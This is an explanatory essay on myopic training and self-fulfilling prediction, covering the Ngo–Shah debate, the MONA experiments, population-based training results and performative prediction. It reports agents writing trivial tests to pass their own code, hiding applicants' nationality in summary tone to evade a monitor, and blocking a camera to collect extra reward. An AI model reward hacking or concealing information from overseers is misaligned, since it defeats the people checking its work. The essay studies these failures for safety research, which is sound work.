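Scoring each output alone takes more effort when training an agent than when training a predictor, because someone has to judge each action before its consequences arrive. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, made this a central objection in his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*. He was concerned about competitiveness, meaning whether a safer system would work well enough for people to choose it over a more dangerous one.

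The dispute is about two kinds of feedback. With reward feedback, a supervisor scores the results, and the training algorithm assigns credit to the earlier actions responsible. With approval feedback, the supervisor scores each action by how good an idea it seems, and the algorithm uses only that score to train the action.

Ngo gives the example of an agent that sends an email. Under reward feedback, the supervisor can give zero reward at first, wait for the reply and then score the result. Under myopic approval, the supervisor has to decide immediately whether sending the email was a good idea. This gets harder as the agent becomes more capable. When a Go program plays better than any human, people can't reliably rate each of its moves, but they can still see whether it won.

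He also doubts that approval is safer in itself. If M(s, a) is the approval for taking action a in situation s, the same judgements can be turned into a reward:

reward = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in the next situation)

If γ = 0.9 and an action with approval 9 leads to a situation where the best action has approval 10, the first action earns a reward of 9 − (0.9 × 10) = 0. An agent that maximises these rewards over the long run chooses the same actions as a myopic agent that maximises approval. A supervisor who approves of whatever seems likely to produce more berries could therefore encourage the same dangerous plans as rewarding the agent for berries would.

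Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that a supervisor's mistakes have different effects under the two kinds of feedback. A small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan the best one available, because the agent searches for whatever scores highest. A small error in approval is less likely to do this, since the supervisor would still have to approve of the steps. Shah's example is a boat-racing program that learned to circle endlessly and collect points without finishing the race. A person judging each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. He argued that a supervisor who wanted berries also wouldn't approve of an attempt to take over the world to get them.

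On competitiveness, Shah answered that somebody always has to predict distant effects, because nobody can wait a century to score an action. He would have the supervisor do this, with help from other AI systems, so that the supervisor stays more capable than the agent. Ngo thought such a supervisor would still mostly judge actions by imagining their results, and that an agent could exploit mistakes in the imagined results too. They agreed that they differed mainly on whether a supervisor can judge actions in any other way, and that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition.

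Shah's argument seems stronger when a plan's steps look strange, as the boat's circling did, than when each step looks sensible. Ngo's objection is also weaker against a separate predictor than against a myopic agent. The divided design still trains its agent on long-run results, so it keeps both the competitive advantage of reward and the danger of getting the reward wrong.

### Testing approval in place of long-run reward

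Google DeepMind later tested Shah's side of the exchange in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), with Shah as the senior author. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains an agent myopically but has an overseer judge whether each action will be useful later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, whereas MONA credits it with r₀ + A, where A is the overseer's approval. The overseer may use any amount of foresight but may not wait to see what the action leads to.

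MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly in a way its designers didn't want. It applies to hacks that take several steps, where an early action prepares a later one. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments.

In the first, a version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated rater scored the tests for correctness, and the code earned its score by passing them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. In a typical case that David Lindner, one of the researchers, described to the podcast host Daniel Filan, the test checks only that an empty list gives zero, and the code then returns zero for every input. The agent trained with MONA got a lower score in training but wrote code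 that did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both methods used the same ratings, but only ordinary training also counted the code's score towards the writing of the tests.

In the second environment, the model reviewed loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always matched the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced an agent that hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, the agent described her debts as low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that her thin margin needed careful consideration. Changing the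 nationality label made this agent's decisions much less accurate but barely affected the accuracy of the MONA agent's decisions.

The monitor had less influence than the set-up suggests. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that long-run reward can teach a model to pass hidden information to a later step, but it's weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding.

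The third environment was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 at every step. The episode ended when the camera saw a box go in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push in both. Agents trained to look further ahead learned to do this, but the fully myopic agent didn't. When the approval contained random errors, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

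The results depend on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of each summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made from it. The hidden signals returned, because summaries that conveyed nationality led to better-scoring decisions. They warn that a prediction market used as the overseer could fail the same way. Traders who spotted the hidden signal would correctly forecast a high reward, so the overseer would approve the summary. A more accurate market would make the oversight worse, because it would better predict the reward gained through the hidden signal.

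Filan doubted how much the programming result showed. If the rater had scored only correctness, trivial tests would have scored as well as thorough ones, and training with MONA would not have favoured either. Lindner replied that the rater probably also scored thorough tests slightly higher, as a human would, and that the team hadn't run the experiment with a score for correctness alone. MONA may therefore need a supervisor who rates the first step of a hack at least slightly below honest work, even without recognising the hack.

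MONA also doesn't prevent single-step reward hacks. The programming agent could still write code that listed the expected answers one by one, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. More generally, the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves its current action. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent. They cite move 37 from the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think people can still notice and fix most reward hacking, but they think it could become necessary for much more capable ones.

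### One network for both jobs

Developers of language models now mostly train prediction and action together. They apply reinforcement learning to the text predictor's own parameters, and Farquhar and colleagues say that developers increasingly reward such models over many steps.

Training a model on rewards changes what its probabilities mean. Suppose that in old news reports a certain sentence continues with "rose" 60 per cent of the time and "fell" 40 per cent. A predictor gets its best expected log score by giving those probabilities. Then suppose that a rater gives answers with "rose" a reward of 1 and answers with "fell" a reward of 0.9. If the model writes "rose" with probability p, its expected reward is p + 0.9(1 − p), which is highest when p = 1, so it does best by always writing "rose". Developers often limit the change by penalising the model for moving too far from its original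 probabilities, but the new probabilities are still not simply forecasts.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to reward this kind of certainty. A developer could ask the model for a probability in words, wait for the event and reward it using the Brier score, one question at a time. That would still be myopic training for accuracy. Prediction is no longer separate from agency when the same parameters also learn from rewards for persuading people, finishing tasks or making money, because those rewards can change the forecasts.

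In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen expected pressure toward agents because customers want a task done more than they want advice about it. Human approval also limits how much they gain from a faster machine. If a person's checks take up half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast trading program can only double the speed. He cites YouTube, which replaced a system for predicting the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. The laboratories are trying to make AIs more agentic because their users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page written to persuade readers that advanced AI is dangerous.

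Gwern also argues that agency makes a system better at prediction. An agent that chooses its data learns faster than one that takes whatever arrives. To find an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth, a learner that picks its own test points can halve the interval each time and finish in ten tries, while a learner given random points needs something like a thousand. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human games didn't contain.

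These examples are better evidence for a loop between prediction and action than for joint training. A separate program could choose the test points, and the predictor could still learn from accuracy alone. AlphaGo's self-play is stronger evidence for joint training, although Go has a perfectly specified goal and an unlimited supply of practice games. Defenders of separation can also point out that language models get much of their knowledge from predicting static text. A developer could keep a frozen copy of such a model as the predictor and train a second copy to act. This would preserve separation, but the developer would have to run two large networks, and the frozen copy would lack whatever the agent learned.

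People who doubt the value of separation also claim that a predictor would influence the world even if it were trained separately from action. It may learn to make its later questions easier. Its forecasts may come true because people act on them. Training may also give it an aim of its own, even if its designers rewarded only accuracy.

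## Does a predictor learn to make its later data easier?

Whether a predictor learns to steer depends mostly on which losses training attributes to each answer. Suppose the newspaper's AI answers one question on Monday and another on Tuesday. If it answers both honestly, its loss is 0.60 each day, or 1.20 in total. If it instead publishes an exaggerated warning on Monday, its answer is less accurate and Monday's loss rises to 0.70. But the warning drives savers to the big banks, which makes Tuesday's question so easy that the loss that day is only 0.10, for a total of 0.80. Under the log score, these losses mean that the honest AI gives a probability of about 55 per cent to what happens on each day, while the steering AI gives 50 per cent on Monday and 90 per cent on Tuesday.

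The example assumes that the warning leaves Monday's own outcome alone, since a forecast that changes its own outcome raises a separate problem.

### Two ways to credit Monday's answer

Let s be the probability that the network gives the exaggerated warning. Its expected losses are:

Monday: 0.60(1 − s) + 0.70s = 0.60 + 0.10s

Tuesday: 0.60(1 − s) + 0.10s = 0.60 − 0.50s

Myopic training adjusts Monday's answer using only the first line. The loss there rises by 0.10 for each unit of s, so training lowers s. Tuesday's update depends on how well the network answered Tuesday's question, but takes the question itself as given. Since s doesn't enter that calculation, training doesn't reinforce the warning for having made the question easy. After many weeks, s is close to zero and the total loss is back at 1.20.

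If training counts both losses against Monday's answer, it minimizes 1.20 − 0.40s. This falls as s rises, so training raises s until the network always gives the warning. The training algorithm needs no information about depositors. A policy-gradient method could try both answers on different Mondays and record the total loss that followed each one.

Even a small weight on later loss is also enough to favor steering. If training multiplies Tuesday's loss by a discount factor γ, steering gives a lower total loss whenever 0.70 + 0.10γ is less than 0.60 + 0.60γ, or when γ is above 0.2.

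### Free riders inside the network

Steering lowers the network's total loss, but in *Partial Agency* Demski argues that training usually reinforces the connections that benefit from steering, not the ones that produce it. Suppose one group of connections produces Monday's warning, and another recognises easy questions and answers them confidently. Tuesday's gradient strengthens only the second group. The warning increases Monday's loss, so each Monday's gradient strengthens connections that favour the honest answer instead. Demski compares the second group to parasites because it benefits from the steering without being penalised for Monday's extra loss.

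The same connections might by chance both produce Monday's warning and answer Tuesday's easy question, in which case Tuesday's gain would strengthen the warning too. Demski thinks this arrangement is fragile. Other connections that can answer the easy question equally well will receive some of the credit, and the rest may not be enough to offset Monday's penalty.

He allows one important exception. If the network contains an inner optimiser, a single coherent structure may both produce the warning and exploit its results. Other parts of the network lack the information to exploit the plan, so the structure that is penalised for the warning also gets the benefit. The steering would last, though, only if training also couldn't easily remove the warning without damaging the Tuesday answers. If some parameter affects only the warning, Monday's loss will still push that parameter towards honesty.

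A commenter on the essay objected that networks that steer might be simpler than networks that don't, so training might find them first. Demski replied that if training penalises steering, it will eventually select networks that don't steer, however common the steering ones are at the start. This argument is about the long run, so a developer who stops training early has less reason to rely on it.

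Rohin Shah suggested instead that the same result occurs because training algorithms usually treat each example as an independent draw, so they can't represent one answer's effect on the next question. Demski at first accepted this but then found a counterexample in Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and past accuracy. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume independent examples, yet free riders still prevent steering from succeeding.

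The losses from Monday and Tuesday show how this happens. Suppose a steering hypothesis starts with 99 per cent of the weight and an honest one with 1 per cent. The steering hypothesis loses 0.10 more each Monday, and both lose 0.10 on the easy Tuesday. Each week therefore multiplies the ratio of the steering hypothesis's weight to the honest one's by e^(−0.10), or about 0.905, and the two weights are about equal after 46 weeks. Eventually the steering hypothesis has too little weight to move the published forecast, and the steering stops.

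### Shared and separate streams of data

Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidate networks, discard the low scorers, and copy the high scorers with small random changes. They don't assign credit to individual answers. A commenter called Ofer proposed them as a counterexample to Demski's argument. He reasoned that if a parameter value makes later examples easier, networks with that value should do better on those examples and so be copied more often.

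Demski answered that the other candidates would get the same easier examples and do just as well on them. Ofer agreed, and in November 2019 he added a note to his comment retracting the argument.

Suppose only one of ten candidates gives the warning. If all ten face the same questions, the nine honest candidates each have a loss of 0.60 on Monday and 0.10 on Tuesday, or 0.70 in total. The steering candidate's total loss is 0.80, so it comes last. But if each candidate has its own stream of questions, which only its own answers can affect, each honest candidate's total loss is 1.20 and the steering candidate comes first. Selection will then favour steering even though nobody trained any of the ten to look ahead.

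Companies could easily create separate streams without meaning to. For example, a company might test ten versions of a recommendation system on ten separate groups of users and keep the version that predicts clicks best. Each version would influence the data used to test it.

### The experiments of 2020

Krueger and colleagues tested this with two very small problems, which they called unit tests. They kept the problems simple so that any learner with a working incentive to steer its later data would probably do so.

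In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, and its objective is to minimise the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step, which makes it trivial to predict. Predicting slightly above 0.5 raises the expected error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, doing this at every step cuts the total expected error from 2 to about 1.25.

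In the second test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it can't see. It gets these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so they wanted the learner to defect. They counted cooperation as a failure because it meant the learner was giving up reward now to improve its situation later.

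Learners trained by ordinary gradient methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, after each interval, replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. Engineers use it to tune settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step). The loss and rewards stayed the same, but many learners failed by steering in the first test and cooperating in the second. They failed more often in larger populations (the sizes ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners) and with shorter intervals.

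Each learner had its own copy of the problem, so their data streams were separate. Population-based training also ranked learners by their performance on the last step of the interval, when a learner that had been steering its data was already benefiting from it.

This doesn't explain why learners failed even when an interval lasted only one step. Krueger and colleagues think selection was also responding to a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last round too, so it tends to get a reward of 0, while a habitual defector tends to get −0.5. Selection therefore copies the cooperator, even though cooperating lowered its current reward.

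They tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced the population method with one that maximised the summed reward over each interval, learners failed only if the interval was longer than one step. To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer selection and a discount factor of zero, so that it kept an average of the rewards that followed each action. In 10 of 30 runs the learner came to cooperate most of the time, and such failures persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. To get this result, they had to give the learner one memory of a punished defection and start it as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise it always learned to defect. The 10 failures are therefore little evidence of how common the problem is, but they show that a zero discount factor doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

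#### The recommender and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each visitor would click and chose an article for the top position. Visitors who liked the top article became more likely to return, and seeing an article always increased their interest in its topic. The recommender therefore changed its audience regardless of what its training rewarded. One type of user typically made up the whole audience within a few hundred steps.

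The researchers compared 20 trials with population-based training against 20 without it, using populations of 20 learners and intervals of 10 steps. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests further. But the extra shift in interests appeared only among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy. Below that level, population-based training produced less shift than ordinary training, perhaps because a weak recommender gained more by improving its predictions than by changing its users.

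The result also depended on the simulation's settings. It held when the starting audience was fairly evenly mixed and the audience changed faster than individual tastes. It doesn't show how much any real news site steers its readers.

As a remedy, they proposed context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If a learner makes a later question easier, another learner gets that question. The method in effect turns separate streams into shared ones, so learners can again free-ride on changes that others made.

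Context swapping reduced steering in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, and no Q-learning run ended mostly cooperating. Cooperation still reached as much as 20 per cent with only ten learners and one-step intervals. In the news simulation, context swapping did not significantly change the shift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues attribute this failure to the sites developing different audiences, so that a recommender that suits one site may be wrong for the next.

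### Making events harder for rival hypotheses

Free riding depends on the steered data being easier for every hypothesis to predict. In 2020 Demski described a contrasting case, which he called Bayesian evolving to extinction, in which a hypothesis gains by causing events that only it predicts.

He imagines a Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are programs. Each program makes predictions and can also write messages in a diagnostic log that people read. Suppose there are ten programs with equal weight, and one writes a stock tip that causes an unusual trade. That program gave the trade a probability of 90 per cent, and the other nine gave it 10 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies the program's odds relative to the rest by nine, so its weight rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The predictor as a whole had given the trade a probability of only 18 per cent, so its log loss is about 1.71. If the program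 had written no tip, and an event to which all ten gave 90 per cent probability had happened instead, the loss would have been about 0.11 and no program would have gained weight.

Demski compares this to a gene that makes an animal release toxic gas. If the gas harms carriers slightly less than other animals, the gene can spread while the population shrinks. A program can benefit in this way without planning to. For example, a program that wrote random messages would gain weight if it predicted their effects better than its rivals did.

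This is an exception to the claim that scoring each answer alone removes the advantage of influencing later data. The predictor as a whole becomes less accurate, so it isn't making its questions easier. The program that writes the stock tip benefits because its rivals can't share the gain, which is consistent with the free-rider argument.

Whether a real predictor would behave like this depends on how its designers build it. A hypothesis in a probability textbook is only an event and can't write messages. Demski thinks the log isn't essential, since people who act on forecasts also give hypotheses a way to affect events. The analogy with neural networks is weaker because gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters, whereas Bayes' rule shifts weight between competing hypotheses. But some researchers suspect that a large network works partly like a collection of competing smaller ones, in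 which case some parts might gain at the expense of others.

### Looking ahead in a fixed text

Language models prepare for later words during training, which can look like steering. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes the two. Most language models are transformers, networks in which the prediction of each word can draw on internal calculations from earlier words. The gradient from a later word therefore flows back into those earlier calculations. After reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model starts retrieving the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is" and the location won't matter until later. It may predict the next word slightly less well because it has used some of its capacity for later words.

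But the model is still doing postdiction, so later losses can improve only its internal preparation, not the words it has to predict.

A commenter on the essay gives an example with Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two. One predictor has to give the tenth number, 55, and a weaker predictor then has to give the eleventh. The first could help the second by hiding the ninth number, 34, in distant decimal places and answering 55.0000000000034. The second would then only need to add 34 and 55. But in training, the second predictor receives the true tenth number, 55, so the hidden digits would make the first predictor's answer less accurate without helping the second.

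The essay also describes informal experiments with stop-gradients, which prevented errors in predicting later words from adjusting earlier calculations. Four models trained this way, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, did worse than ordinary models, and the gap widened with size. The essay gives no figures, so the evidence is slight. If the pattern holds, designers who require this stricter form of myopia would lose accuracy without removing any incentive to steer, because training on fixed text doesn't create one.

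Testing a finished language model for steering is harder than testing Krueger's small learners. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a November 2023 post by one of the 2020 paper's researchers, suggests training a language model on the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of zero and checking whether it cooperates. The post reports no results. A model might cooperate only because it imitates people who plan ahead, or it might recognise the test from a paper in its training data. One suggestion for avoiding imitation is to run the test in an invented language.

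The test in *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* may have a similar problem. It checks whether a model avoids a harmless first word when that word would lead to an offensive reply. A commenter pointed out that the preceding text could make such replies unlikely, so a model that only predicted the next word well would avoid that first word too. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a language model plays against a copy of itself. The two copies choose independently, so the game doesn't test whether a model will give up reward now to get an easier question later. Nobody seems to have published a replication of Krueger's unit tests on language models yet.

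### Training on text that models wrote

A model's training text is no longer independent of its predictions once earlier versions have written some of it. If λ is the share of model-written text, a simple version of the loop is:

next training data = (1 − λ) × human text + λ × the model's own text

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the case where λ is 1, meaning each model learns only from its predecessor. In the earlier example, where the sentence continues with "rose" 60 per cent of the time and "fell" 40 per cent, the loop eventually produces only one of the two words, and there is a 60 per cent chance that this word is "rose".

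Chance drives this collapse. If a developer trains each model on only 20 sentences, a word with a 5 per cent share will be missing from about 36 per cent of samples. A model that never sees the word will never write it, so its successors won't see it either. Eventually only one word remains, and the text is perfectly predictable. The models have influenced their later data, but training never rewarded them for doing so. The text would be equally predictable whichever word remained, and each word's probability of remaining equals its original share.

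*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows why ordinary retraining contains no such reward. Let Pₜ be the probabilities the model gives to the next word after round t, and Qₜ the actual frequencies in the next training set. Training minimises the loss separately for each preceding context, so with enough data the result is:

Pₜ₊₁ = Qₜ

The new model copies the mixture it receives. Training does not reward it for how its text changes the next mixture, just as it does not reward Monday's answer for making Tuesday's question easy.

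The same equation shows how a little human text can stabilise the loop. If the model currently writes "rose" 80 per cent of the time and each new training set is 10 per cent human, the 20-point gap from human usage shrinks to 18 points after one round and about 2.4 after twenty. This calculation ignores the sampling errors that cause the collapse. *LLM Biases* (2026) models a system that retrains on a mix of users' own choices and choices shaped by an AI assistant, and proves that the outputs become more concentrated over repeated rounds even though, again, nothing in the model rewards concentration.

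Feedback can also make a model's task harder. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a model summarised passages of a book, then summarised the summaries. After each round of training it wrote different summaries, so its next task contained text unlike anything it had trained on. The researchers treated this as an unwanted side effect and didn't measure its size.

Selection changes the result by giving the retraining loop a direction. Suppose people keep sentences with "rose" twice as often as sentences with "fell", and the developer trains each new model on what they keep. The share of "rose" goes from 60 per cent to 75, then 86, then 92. It would shrink if people preferred "fell". *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports a 2024 result that such loops converge on whatever gets the highest expected reward from the people selecting. *When AI Reviews Its Own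 Code* (2026) says automated selection can likewise turn retraining into an indirect way of optimising for a reward model's preferences.

People may select which machine-written text becomes training data without any developer asking them to. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), people and institutions decide which machine-written text persists in a community, and that text becomes future training data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites 2026 research in which feedback from deployed models amplified a bias in preferences over repeated retraining.

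These forms of selection reward text that people or reward models like, which isn't necessarily easy to predict. A developer could reward predictability directly by running several lines of models, retraining each on text from its own users, and keeping the line with the lowest loss on that text. A line whose users had begun to write in stock phrases would have an advantage, even if every update within it were myopic. Scoring all the lines on the same newly written human text would remove most of that advantage, because a line could no longer improve its score by changing how its users write.

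## Which self-fulfilling prediction does a predictor give?

Scoring each answer separately removes the reward for making later questions easier, but not the reward for a forecast that changes the outcome it predicts.

Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019) illustrates this problem with an AI that answers questions about the future and is trained to reduce its prediction errors. An engineer argues that, for such a machine, giving an answer is the same as expecting an observation. The probability of an event given that the machine predicts it then becomes the probability of the event given the event, which is one. On this reasoning, any prediction the machine makes looks certain to come true.

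The underlying argument holds without that paradox. If several forecasts would each come true once published, accuracy doesn't determine which one a predictor gives. That depends on details of the training method, and two methods that both score one answer at a time can produce different forecasts.

### A forecast that causes the run

Suppose the chance of a bank run is 5 per cent whenever the newspaper's AI publishes a figure of 20 per cent or less, and 99 per cent whenever it publishes 80 per cent or more. Between those figures the chance rises in a straight line. Three forecasts are then self-fulfilling:

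| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.199 |
| 46% | 46% | 0.691 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.056 |

The first loss, for example, is −(0.05 × ln 0.05 + 0.95 × ln 0.95). All three forecasts are accurate, but a run that is 99 per cent likely is easier to predict than the absence of a run when that is 95 per cent likely. No other figure has a lower expected loss than 99 per cent, so a predictor that picks the forecast with the best expected score announces a 99 per cent chance of a run, regardless of the cost to depositors.

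The predictor doesn't need to prefer bank runs to give the alarming forecast. If a high figure led to a run only 90 per cent of the time, that forecast would have a loss of about 0.325, and the calm one would have a lower loss.

### Why the best score can go to a wrong forecast

The forecast of a run is at least accurate, because the curve is flat near 99 per cent, so a small change in the published figure doesn't change the chance of a run. Where the curve slopes, the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate.

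Take a forecast of a candidate's chance of winning an election, where a higher figure attracts more volunteers. Suppose the chance of winning is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p once the newspaper has published p. The only self-fulfilling forecast is one third. Under the Brier score, the expected loss for any p is:

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.2p²

Forecasting a one-third chance of winning has a loss of 0.222, and forecasting zero has a loss of 0.200. The best-scoring forecast is therefore zero, even though the candidate wins one time in five when that forecast is made.

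We can see where the gain comes from by splitting the same loss into two parts:

expected loss = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first part is the forecast's error, and the second is the uncertainty of the outcome. Announcing zero adds 0.04 to the first part but lowers the second from 0.222 to 0.160, because it discourages the volunteers and makes defeat more certain. The score improves because the uncertainty falls by more than the error rises.

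Switching to the log score helps only partly. It rules out a forecast of zero, because the penalty would be infinite if the candidate won. But the forecast with the best expected score is still only about 18 per cent, and the candidate's actual chance under that forecast is about 27 per cent.

Setting the slope of the Brier loss to zero gives a simple rule for any best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1:

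p − f(p) = (slope of f at p) × (p − ½)

If readers' reactions make f rise, the best-scoring forecast exaggerates, so it is too high when above 50 per cent and too low when below. The error disappears only if f is flat at that forecast or the forecast is exactly 50 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, when response curves vary at random under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

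They also bound the error in terms of L, the steepest slope of f. Under the Brier score with two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast p is at most L × |p − ½| from the true chance. If L is below 1, it is also at most L/(1 − L) × |p − ½| from the fixed point. In the election example, these limits are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and (0.4/0.6) × 0.5 = 1/3, and the forecast of zero reaches both. The error is therefore sure to be small if readers respond weakly to the forecast, but it can be large even if they respond only moderately.

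Oesterheld and colleagues simulated predictions over five outcomes with randomly drawn response functions to see how large the errors might be. Of 1,000 runs, 948 finished within the time limit. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. Because the functions were random, we can't infer from this figure how strongly real readers respond.

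### Retraining on what happened

So far the predictor has chosen the forecast with the best expected score, taking its own effect into account. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such a forecast "performatively optimal". It calls a forecast "performatively stable" if it is the best response to the outcomes it produces. With a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. In the election example, zero is optimal and one third is stable.

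Retraining can find the stable forecast. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast of zero for many similar candidates and then retrains its AI on the results. The candidates won 20 per cent of the time, so the new AI forecasts 20 per cent. Publishing that forecast raises the share of winners to 28 per cent, so the next AI forecasts 28 per cent. The one after that forecasts 31.2 per cent, and the forecasts converge to one third. The slope is 0.4, so each round removes 60 per cent of the remaining gap. Retraining moves away from zero, even though zero has the better score, because each new AI is fitted to the latest results without accounting for how its own forecast will change the next ones.

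Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the outcomes shift when the model changes by a given amount. The loss must be curved, with minimum curvature γ, and smooth, with a gradient that changes at a rate of at most β. For a single probability under the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that the slope of f stays below 1, as it does in the election example.

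The bank example doesn't, because its curve has a slope of about 1.57 in the middle. Retraining still settles there, but the starting forecast determines where. From 40 per cent, the forecasts go to 36, 31, 22, 7 and finally 5. From 50 per cent, they go to 52, 55, 60, 68, 80 and finally 99. The forecast of 46 per cent is also self-fulfilling, but any small departure from it grows with each round of retraining.

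Retraining may also never settle on one forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the event always happens if the forecast is below one half and never happens otherwise. No stable forecast exists, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Drivers could create this situation if they all avoided any road forecast to be busy. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls a prediction self-refuting if making it reduces the chance that it comes true.

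*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal in the loss their users experience, and develops algorithms that minimise this loss directly. Minimising this loss could suit a lender, who benefits from a model that leads to fewer bad loans. But it is the wrong target for the newspaper, because the same method would lead it to predict the run.

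Accuracy can also be too weak a standard. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data while making forecasts that no feasible computation can distinguish from the true outcomes. It also raises the question of whether such predictors are valuable. In the bank example, the forecasts of 5 and 99 per cent would both pass such a test, because each agrees with the outcomes that follow it.

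### Why ordinary gradient training ignores the effect

Gradient training usually takes many small steps instead of retraining fully each time, but it can lead to the same stable forecasts. In the election example, the slope of the full expected loss is 0.4p. It is positive at one third, so following it would lower the forecast all the way to zero. If training instead treats the chance of winning as fixed, the slope is:

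2(p − f(p)) = 1.2p − 0.4

This is zero when the forecast is one third. It raises lower forecasts and reduces higher ones. This is the stop-gradient rule applied to a prediction's own outcome.

Designers may get this rule without adding it. In ordinary supervised training, the predictor gives a probability, the candidate wins or loses, and the algorithm calculates how the loss for that result would change with the probability. This calculation leaves out any volunteers who would have turned up under a different forecast. The resulting slope, averaged over wins and losses, equals the stop-gradient slope. Treutlein and Hudson derived this result in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, and it later became part of the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues. That paper proves that small stop-gradient steps converge to a fixed point if they start close enough to it and readers' responses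 at that point are weak enough.

Other methods restore the incentive. A policy-gradient method can try several forecasts and compare the average scores that follow them. The average loss would be 0.222 for a forecast of one third and 0.200 for a forecast of zero, so the method would move towards zero. Q-learning on the same scores does this too, and a search over training settings can do it if the developer keeps the version with the best total score.

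This affects a seemingly safe form of myopic training, in which a developer uses the Brier score to reward a language model's stated probabilities one question at a time. If the model publishes forecasts on open questions, policy-gradient training on the results rewards it for announcing the run. Supervised training on the same questions would not, even though both methods are myopic. LawZero's rule of consequence invariance would rule out the policy-gradient version because the training signal in that version depends on what the forecast causes.

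Oesterheld and colleagues think stop-gradient training could be safer because the forecasts are honest and nothing optimises the choice between fixed points. But the fixed point the predictor reaches still has consequences. A newspaper whose first forecast happened to be 50 per cent would also end up announcing the run under stop-gradient training, though only because of where it started.

### A predictor that announces one outcome

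Many predictors output a single sample instead of a list of probabilities. A language model asked for next year's budget speech can't list a probability for every possible speech, so it writes one, drawn at random according to its probabilities. Sampling changes how self-fulfilling predictions behave in training.

*Predictors as Agents* originally argued that such a system would learn to choose the self-fulfilling prediction whose outcome is easiest to predict. In its example, a system in an AI laboratory predicts what a camera there will show. Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and consults the system. If it predicts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. The essay claimed that the system would pick whichever outcome was simpler to predict, and that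 a powerful enough predictor might even predict a speech that caused its listeners to behave in some extreme but very predictable way.

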